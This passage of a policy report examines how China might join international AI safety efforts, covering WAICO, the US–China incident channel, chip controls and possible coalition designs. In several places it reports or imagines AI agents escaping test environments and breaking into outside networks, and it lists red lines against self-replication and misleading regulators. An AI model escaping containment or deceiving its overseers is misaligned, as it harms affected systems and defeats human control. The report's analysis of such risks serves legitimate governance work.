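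The most detailed official account of the risks is in National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which China's internet regulator supervised. Chinese frameworks have covered loss of control since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the new preface, the committee goes further and warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement. It urges vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. The framework is guidance, and the committee still calls innovation and development the first priority.

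### China's international institutions

China's counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Some of its members can test models, but the association has no testing programme comparable to the British institute's.

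In July 2025 the Chinese government published a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance (full text in Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan describes AI as an international public good, and most of its points concern infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. The point on safety proposes risk assessment, a common testing system, and sharing information about threats. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

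Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Another eight countries had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. These countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam and Iran. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed in July.

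WAICO is still being set up. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that it had 38 founding members and that China was the first to approve the agreement, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified on 6 November. Russia approved it on 26 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru lists that date for both the Russian government's decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two. Members first met in Beijing in November. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics there, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

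A council of member states will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Its three priorities are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Safety is among its general aims, but testing frontier models is not a priority. Members get more tangible benefits from the development work. At the conference where WAICO debuted, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

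Some WAICO members also belong to groups that do not include China. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Norwegian and Finnish Call, and Kenya is also a member of the international testing network. Their governments evidently see no contradiction between asking for frontier models to be controlled and joining an organisation led by a country that builds them.

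### The response to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, which he said would require Chinese cooperation. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily compared the American developers' proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

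The committee published Framework 3.0 on the same day as Guo's first remarks. Guo was noticeably milder on 15 September, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risks. He wanted governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI did not get out of control, and said that no country or company could find a solution alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). In that answer, he neither endorsed a slowdown nor dismissed the danger.

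Other officials were more specific. On 1 September Wang Lihong, of the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents had done. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. He also singled out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure. Beijing's idea of AI safety therefore includes protection from American models and from dissent, so a foreign government could share only part of its agenda.

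Chinese executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia thinks Amodei and the Chinese government agree on more than people assume, according to enikos.gr's summary of his remarks to the Guardian. That same week, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Official Chinese documents are closer to Anthropic's position than Trump is, at least on whether the danger exists.

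### Closed networks and the fear of revealing secrets

China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes, so its experts do not help write the common testing methods that other governments may later ask Chinese companies to use. Members have good reason to keep their most sensitive techniques from a rival. It is also unclear which Chinese body they should invite, because the association formed in 2025 is not a government agency.

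These reasons apply much less to the network's ordinary work. Institutes have compared scores on school mathematics and translated prompts into Mandarin, and a Chinese team could have helped with both without learning anything sensitive. Britain involved China in the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition had a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel.

Testing unreleased frontier models is a harder problem because American companies would be very unlikely to show their secrets to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies have the same worry about American officials. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) thought rivals could most safely cooperate on verification methods and shared procedures, and that joint evaluations carried more risk of exposing secrets.

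Anyone can download many of the Chinese models, so secrecy is no longer an obstacle to testing them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without asking permission. It found that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But the center also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, which made it easy for Beijing to regard the whole exercise as political. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a joint test that covered an agreed list of dangers.

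### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Many Chinese developers got around the limits by renting computing power in other countries. A new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in China for the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

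Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is already forcing Chinese AI development to slow, and an agreement on restraint would mean voluntarily accepting further limits.

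The controls would also hinder verification. Inspectors would want a full list of China's AI chips, including smuggled ones. To provide it, the Chinese government would have to admit to the smuggling and reveal where the chips were. It would be unlikely to do so without a promise that Washington would not use the list to find and punish the suppliers.

Export controls do not rule out agreements between rivals. While the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, from around 1950 until 1994, the two superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground, negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their missiles. They could do so partly because the Soviet Union already had the weapons in question, whereas the present controls are meant to keep China from getting more of what an AI agreement would limit. A recent agreement may be a closer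 parallel. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, although the chip controls remained in force.

A middle-power coalition cannot lift these controls, but it can leave them out of its own agreement. It could ask China to report incidents and test for dangerous abilities, neither of which requires counting chips.

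### Who gains from a slowdown

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, believes China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and sees calls for a pause as an attempt to fix the American lead in place (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). Xin Qiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly argues that rules for AI must not lock in existing advantages (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026)). Amodei's proposal gives good grounds for this suspicion, since he wanted to preserve as much as possible of the democracies' lead over authoritarian states and to continue the chip controls.

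However, who benefits depends on the kind of limit. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, as Finke also assumes, and that both countries would improve at the same speed without a limit.

| Limit that both countries accept | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Stop for six months | Still seven months when work resumes |
| Develop at half speed | Grows to fourteen months, because the same distance takes twice as long |
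| Stop at a ceiling that American developers would reach in six months | Disappears after thirteen months, when China reaches the ceiling |

A general slowdown would therefore do roughly what Beijing fears, but a common ceiling would let China catch up. Washington is more likely to object to a ceiling, since it would have to give up its lead for as long as the ceiling lasted. China might take longer than thirteen months to catch up, because its developers learn from American releases and the chip controls would still hold them back. Even so, it would have a much better reason to accept a ceiling than a pause, and a coalition that wants Chinese support should treat the two as separate proposals.

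### The preference for the United Nations

Guo repeated in September that China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance. China has the support of many developing countries there and a veto in the Security Council, so it has reason to be wary of texts that six or twenty governments have written elsewhere and then opened for signature.

But this preference is flexible. China Economic Review, citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, even though its members promise to support the UN and António Guterres attended the signing. China also joined the Bletchley Declaration with only 27 other countries and the EU. It seems to object less to small groups than to groups whose rules it has no part in drafting. A coalition could partly meet that objection by publishing drafts and inviting Chinese comments before asking China to sign.

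### Open-weight models

Chinese developers have more to lose than American ones from rules against publishing a model's parameters. Open-weight release has helped them win users around the world who might not trust a service run from China. They also argue that publishing parameters improves safety, because cybersecurity teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. For example, Hugging Face used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents.

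Many of the safeguards in recent declarations do not work on a model that anyone can copy. But a rule allowing only closed models would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, so Chinese companies could reasonably suspect its purpose.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this conflict. Developers could keep publishing models unless tests showed that a model would substantially help with, for example, biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The decision would come before release, while the developer still controlled the model. Chinese companies already do not publish all their models. Alibaba, for instance, did not release the parameters of its large Qwen3-Max model in 2025. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a threshold that stopped the most dangerous closed models would soon affect open ones too.

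### The coalition's ties to Washington

China has reason to doubt that the middle powers are independent of the United States. The Netherlands and Japan, which signed the Paris Call, restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China in line with American policy. Britain relies on American goodwill for its access to unreleased models, and could lose that access if Washington thought British testers were sharing their findings with Beijing. The EU has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az.

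The same article reports that Beijing invited the European Commission to join WAICO, and that the Commission had told national experts about the offer but had not announced an answer. A commentary from Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service argues that the EU's regulatory approach is unlikely to be compatible with the new organisation. China has also invited the United States. China's ambassador there, Xie Feng, wrote in November that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

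An ally of the United States can still deal with China where their interests coincide, but states that have good relations with both countries, such as Singapore, are more convincing intermediaries. In 2025 Singapore brought together more than a hundred researchers and officials, including people from Tsinghua, OpenAI and Anthropic, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research.

### What scientists have agreed unofficially

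Chinese and foreign scientists have agreed on limits much more easily than their governments have. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and, on the Chinese side, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua.

At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. An AI system should not:

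1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

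In Venice that September, the participants turned to enforcement. They suggested that states agree on emergency measures, require developers to demonstrate safety before crossing set thresholds, and fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require internal checks and outside evaluation before release, and to agree on red lines that others could verify.

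The red lines are more specific than anything China has signed as a state. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at Seoul described similar dangers, but without China. The statements are not binding, and their signatories are mostly scientists who were already worried about AI. They show that a Chinese negotiator could get expert advice at home in favour of outside evaluation, and that the two sides would not have to begin by arguing about what the dangers are. They do not show that the Chinese government would accept such evaluation.

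### Three designs for including China

A coalition could include China as a founder, or write its agreement first and let China join later. Alternatively, China and the coalition could make separate commitments linked by common technical standards. Stanford HAI's list of 89 notable models from 2025 gives a rough idea of how many models each option would cover. Of these, 31 came from China and Hong Kong, and only 8 from all other countries outside the United States. The figures below assume that every country except the United States takes part.

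| Design | What it costs in content | Notable models covered |
|---|---|---|
| China as a founder | Beijing can remove any duty that it would not accept at home | 39 of 89 |
| China joins later | The first text can be strict, but members may have to change it or pay to attract China | 8 of 89 until China joins |
| Parallel commitments with shared standards | The two sides agree on definitions and tests, while each decides what happens when a model fails | Up to 39 of 89, with unequal duties |

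An agreement with China as a founder would probably resemble the Bletchley Declaration with a few practical additions, such as a common form for reporting incidents and a ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons. China would be unlikely to accept foreign evaluators inside its laboratories. It has not proposed independent monitors for its own laboratories, as Anthropic has for American ones, and relies instead on duties for developers, state standards and outside tests. Some American allies might also refuse to join. A promise by a great power is also hard to enforce. Finke expects that a great power that broke such an agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, unless the parties had built technical means of stopping one another.

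Letting China join later protects the text from this kind of dilution. China has often joined treaties that others wrote, though seldom quickly. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, almost 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful case. China stayed out in 1987 because replacing ozone-depleting chemicals was expensive for a poor country. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay such costs, and agreed to raise it from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991.

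An equivalent incentive for AI would have to be something that China still lacks. Money would hardly matter to its government now. Advanced chips would matter, but the United States controls them. A coalition could offer Chinese companies easier access to its markets or give Chinese institutes a real vote on testing standards. The coalition would give up less by offering the vote. Until China joined, the strongest open-weight models would mostly come from outside the agreement.

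Parallel commitments require the least trust between the two sides. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 international policy documents, favours cooperation in particular fields over a comprehensive agreement on principles. For frontier AI, experts from both sides could begin with one danger, such as models helping people develop biological weapons, and agree on what a test must include, how many attempts the model gets and what score counts as dangerous. Each side would then test its own developers' models, publish the results in the same format and apply its own law.

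Neither side could take the other's results on trust, but each could check the other's testing using open-weight models. If a Chinese and a British institute tested the same downloadable model and got similar scores, each would have some reason to believe the other's results for models it could not see. If the scores differed, the teams could compare their methods, as American and Singaporean testers did when their mathematics results disagreed. They could start with harmless questions and keep the dangerous ones secret. Comparing results this way would reveal poor testing, but not whether a government that tested the shared model honestly was lying about a secret one.

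The greatest weakness of the parallel design is that failing a test might have serious consequences in Europe and none in China, or the other way round. The commitments Chinese companies made in 2024 do not require them to stop, so a shared danger score would have little effect on them until Beijing added that requirement. It could do so through the mandatory standard for AI agents that it is already drafting.

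Choosing this design would not rule out the other two. Governments that had used the same tests for a few years could turn them into a treaty more easily than governments starting from nothing, and China would already have helped write the technical part. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa could propose the same incident form to WAICO and to the experts following up the Norwegian and Finnish Call. They could take this small first step without prior approval from Washington or Beijing.

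## The United States–China AI dialogue and US-led coalitions

In September 2026, while other governments looked for ways to include China, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. No other country takes part in either. The United States also leads several groups, and several governments that signed the autumn's safety calls have joined one of them.

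### The September agreement

US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year both governments agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled because the political and technical officials on the two sides did not match. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

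Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now leads the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. The two also run the trade negotiations, and they held the first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September they negotiated for twelve hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent said afterwards that they wanted an "incident line" and shared protocols for the worst dangers. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* lists these dangers as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

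Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The AI agreement is seventh in the official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and is three short sentences long. The two countries will hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

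The White House published almost the same sentences, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", or "SI", and said the two leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese list contains no such agreement, and the foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. US officials use "SI" for AI of every kind, so when Trump says he and Xi discussed SI, he does not necessarily mean machines far more capable than people. The difference is harmless in a short statement, but in a detailed agreement one side might argue that an "SI incident" had to involve an unusually capable system.

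### An incident without a definition

Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the September texts do not define an incident. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times quoted before the November talks, wondered whether the theft of a model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

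These details matter a great deal in practice. Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. For the channel to help, five things have to happen quickly:

1. The developer notices the break-in and tells the US government. This may take a while. The break-in at the Australian health site in June 2026 became public only in September.
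2. American officials decide that the event is serious enough to report. Without a definition, they may prefer to wait until they know how much damage the agent has done.
3. Someone in Beijing answers who can act on the message. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but the people who need to know might work for China's internet regulator, its security ministry or its armed forces.
4. The Americans convince the Chinese that this is an accident. The best evidence would be the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, but those could also reveal what the model can do and which software flaws it used.
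5. The two sides stop the agent. The developer may be able to switch it off, but the electricity company may need technical help to find out whether it left anything behind.

The fourth step is probably the hardest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be an improvement, but that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The hotline would be even less useful if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model in an attack, because Beijing might know nothing about it and be unable to give Washington an explanation.

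The usual comparison is with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Their agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable. A second agreement, in 1971, required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Bessent and He are trying to settle the channel and the rules for when to use it at the same time, for a technology that changes much faster.

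The United States and China also have to overcome some suspicion about who causes incidents. In September, Bessent said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was to blame for the attack on the software site Hugging Face (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Two months later, he said that any SI-based attack came from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His September example contradicts this.

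### The Shenzhen meeting

Expectations rose before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. An exchange about testing would be a significant advance because testing is where China has been most isolated from other countries' institutes.

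The public accounts of the meeting were much vaguer. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. Back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and later of "moderate regulations", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

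| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI"; meet again by November | The same for "AI"; meet again in November | Agenda and technical members |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts, who answers and what they must disclose |
| General limits (November) | "Minimum guardrails"; "moderate regulations" | Coordinate against safety risks; keep AI under human control | Any particular limit |
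| Military decisions (November) | Humans always involved; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Nothing specific in writing | Which decisions, and how much human involvement |

The last row comes from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put the understanding in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither has explained how it would work or be monitored. Bessent's sentence contains two standards. Humans would take part in every military decision, but the ban on autonomy would cover only "major" actions. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds takes part in the decision, but may not meaningfully make it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told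 VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The understanding may still have some value, because it would extend the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to other major uses of force, and a later government could put it in writing. But five days after Xi left Washington in September, the US defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so the US armed forces evidently don't expect the understanding to restrict them much.

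The formal dialogue was due to continue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December there was no published outcome, and the incident channel still had no public rules.

### The proposal at Évian and the White House code

The idea of an American-led coalition on AI risk came from AI companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for one at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it, according to BetaKit.

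The request makes sense from a developer's point of view, because only the US government can impose the same rules on all of the developer's American rivals.

Others were more doubtful. At the Ottawa meeting that week, the advocate who described worried laboratory staff added that they did not consider the American government a reliable partner on safety. A policy adviser there conceded that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", since Canada lacked the chips to back up the demand. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition of middle powers. Carney has since kept both options open, and Canada signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call and the Paris Call without waiting for American leadership.

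The White House has preferred to deal with American companies, and in September 2026 companies agreed to a voluntary code there. A domestic code could in principle cover developers such as Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But like other company commitments, it is weak because it is voluntary, and other governments have no part in enforcing it. Bessent's remarks that month suggest the administration wants responsibility to stay with the developers. He said they could slow down whenever they liked, and he opposed giving them legal immunity. If courts held developers liable for what their agents do, that would probably change the developers' behaviour more than the code would.

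### Pax Silica and the safety coalition's members

The main coalition Washington has built focuses on supply chains. On 15 November 2026, members of its Pax Silica initiative signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technologies and infrastructure needed for advanced AI and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Anews lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

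Five of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the United States had already signed a safety call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish Call, and Japan and Britain had joined the Paris Call by 10 November. The Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the declaration a week later. All of these except Sweden took part in the launch of the September Call.

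The overlap is greatest among the governments with the most leverage over chips:

| Supplier | Safety call | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | September Call and Paris Call | Due to sign a week later |
| Germany | September Call | Due to sign a week later |
| Japan | Paris Call | Signed |
| South Korea | Neither at launch | Signed |
| Taiwan | Neither at launch | Not a signatory |

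Every government in the table that had signed a safety call had also joined the American declaration or was about to. The reported terms do not forbid members from refusing export licences. But a government that has just promised to help secure the supply of AI chips would find it awkward to threaten that supply, and Washington could fairly accuse it of breaking its promise. Diversifying suppliers, as the declaration intends, would also weaken the threat over time, because ASML's machines or Korean memory give leverage only while American companies cannot get them elsewhere.

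Membership might give these countries a milder kind of influence. The State Department came close to admitting that the United States needs them when it said that no nation could secure the foundations of the "SI era" alone. The Netherlands or Japan could propose in a working group that anyone who buys the best chips through the group's trusted suppliers should test frontier models for dangerous abilities. American officials would have to agree, so the proposal could not force a policy on Washington, but it could spread a rule Washington already accepted. It would also confirm China's suspicion that the safety coalition and the chip coalition consist of the same countries.

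### The case that the two powers make the others marginal

On one view, the talks between Trump and Xi matter far more than any of these efforts. American and Chinese developers produced about nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, and the June suspension showed how quickly a government can stop a company within its jurisdiction. If the two governments agreed on a danger threshold, it would cover most of the world's frontier development whatever other countries signed, and no declaration from Oslo or Paris could replace their consent. Bessent's schedule gives some idea of American priorities. He took part in the Paris meeting on 9 November, where the United States signed nothing, and ten days later he was in Shenzhen with the president.

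The weakness of this view is that it compares the coalitions' actual texts with a bilateral deal that does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its work to China because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI's average estimate of the lead was seven months. Chan thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to talk, but it probably also makes him less willing to accept limits.

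The dialogue is also exposed to trade disputes because the same officials handle both. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new restrictions on Chinese access to chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The leaders met anyway, so the talks can survive some friction. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. But the dialogue has had too few meetings to become very independent of the wider relationship.

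### What others could supply

The second view is that other countries can prepare standards, tests and a neutral venue for the two powers to adopt. The case is strongest for standards. Bessent and He need a definition of an incident, and the EU's Code of Practice already has categories of serious incident, with reporting deadlines of a few days. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, so the companies most likely to trigger a call from Washington should already have procedures for such reports. The Paris Call also proposes reporting warning signs before harm occurs. Both governments could test a definition on the Hugging Face attack, using the UN panel's account of it.

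Testing is also a good candidate for borrowing, though politically harder. The international network of institutes finished its guide to automated evaluation in July with American participation. If Bessent's exchange on testing takes place, his officials could bring that guide, though China had no part in writing it and would want changes. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the United States and China keep to a modest exchange of technical practices and leave out export controls and open-weight policy. Borrowing the guide would fit within such an exchange.

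A neutral venue seems less useful now. Geneva hosted the talks in 2024, but in 2026 the two sides willingly met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. They would need Switzerland or Singapore to host mainly if relations became so bad that neither leader wanted to visit the other.

The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is a small precedent for help from third countries. The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva, and the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Commercially available Norwegian machines encrypted the messages, so neither superpower had to show the other its secret methods. Publicly available testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, could serve the same purpose for the United States and China, because both could examine it. The precedent is limited because the superpowers had already decided that they wanted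 a hotline.

There is no public evidence so far that the United States or China has used anything from a middle-power text in their dialogue. American policy in 2026 has been inconsistent. The White House asked developers in September to withhold models from Britain's institute, then relented in October. Michael Kratsios also repeated his usual warning about global governance in connection with the China dialogue. He might accept a technical definition from a middle-power text but still reject any institution that came with it.

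The bilateral and wider efforts could also hinder each other. If Trump and Xi announced very weak "minimum guardrails", other governments would find it harder to ask companies for more, and some might use the announcement as a reason to stop trying. The two powers could lead many other countries to accept a low standard, as with the G20's Carolina Principles.

A coalition has reasons to continue even if the US–China channel works perfectly, because it carries warnings only between those two countries. The September agreement would not have required either government to tell Australia when the OpenAI agent entered the Australian site. Countries that share incident reports with one another would fill some of that gap, and they could offer the same reporting form to the United States and China.

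They would do best to offer it soon, before Bessent's and He's staff write their protocols. A two-page definition of an incident, tested on the cases of summer 2026, would probably help those officials more than another declaration. Britain has an early opportunity with the standards its institute is due to publish before the Miami summit, which both Trump and Xi plan to attend.
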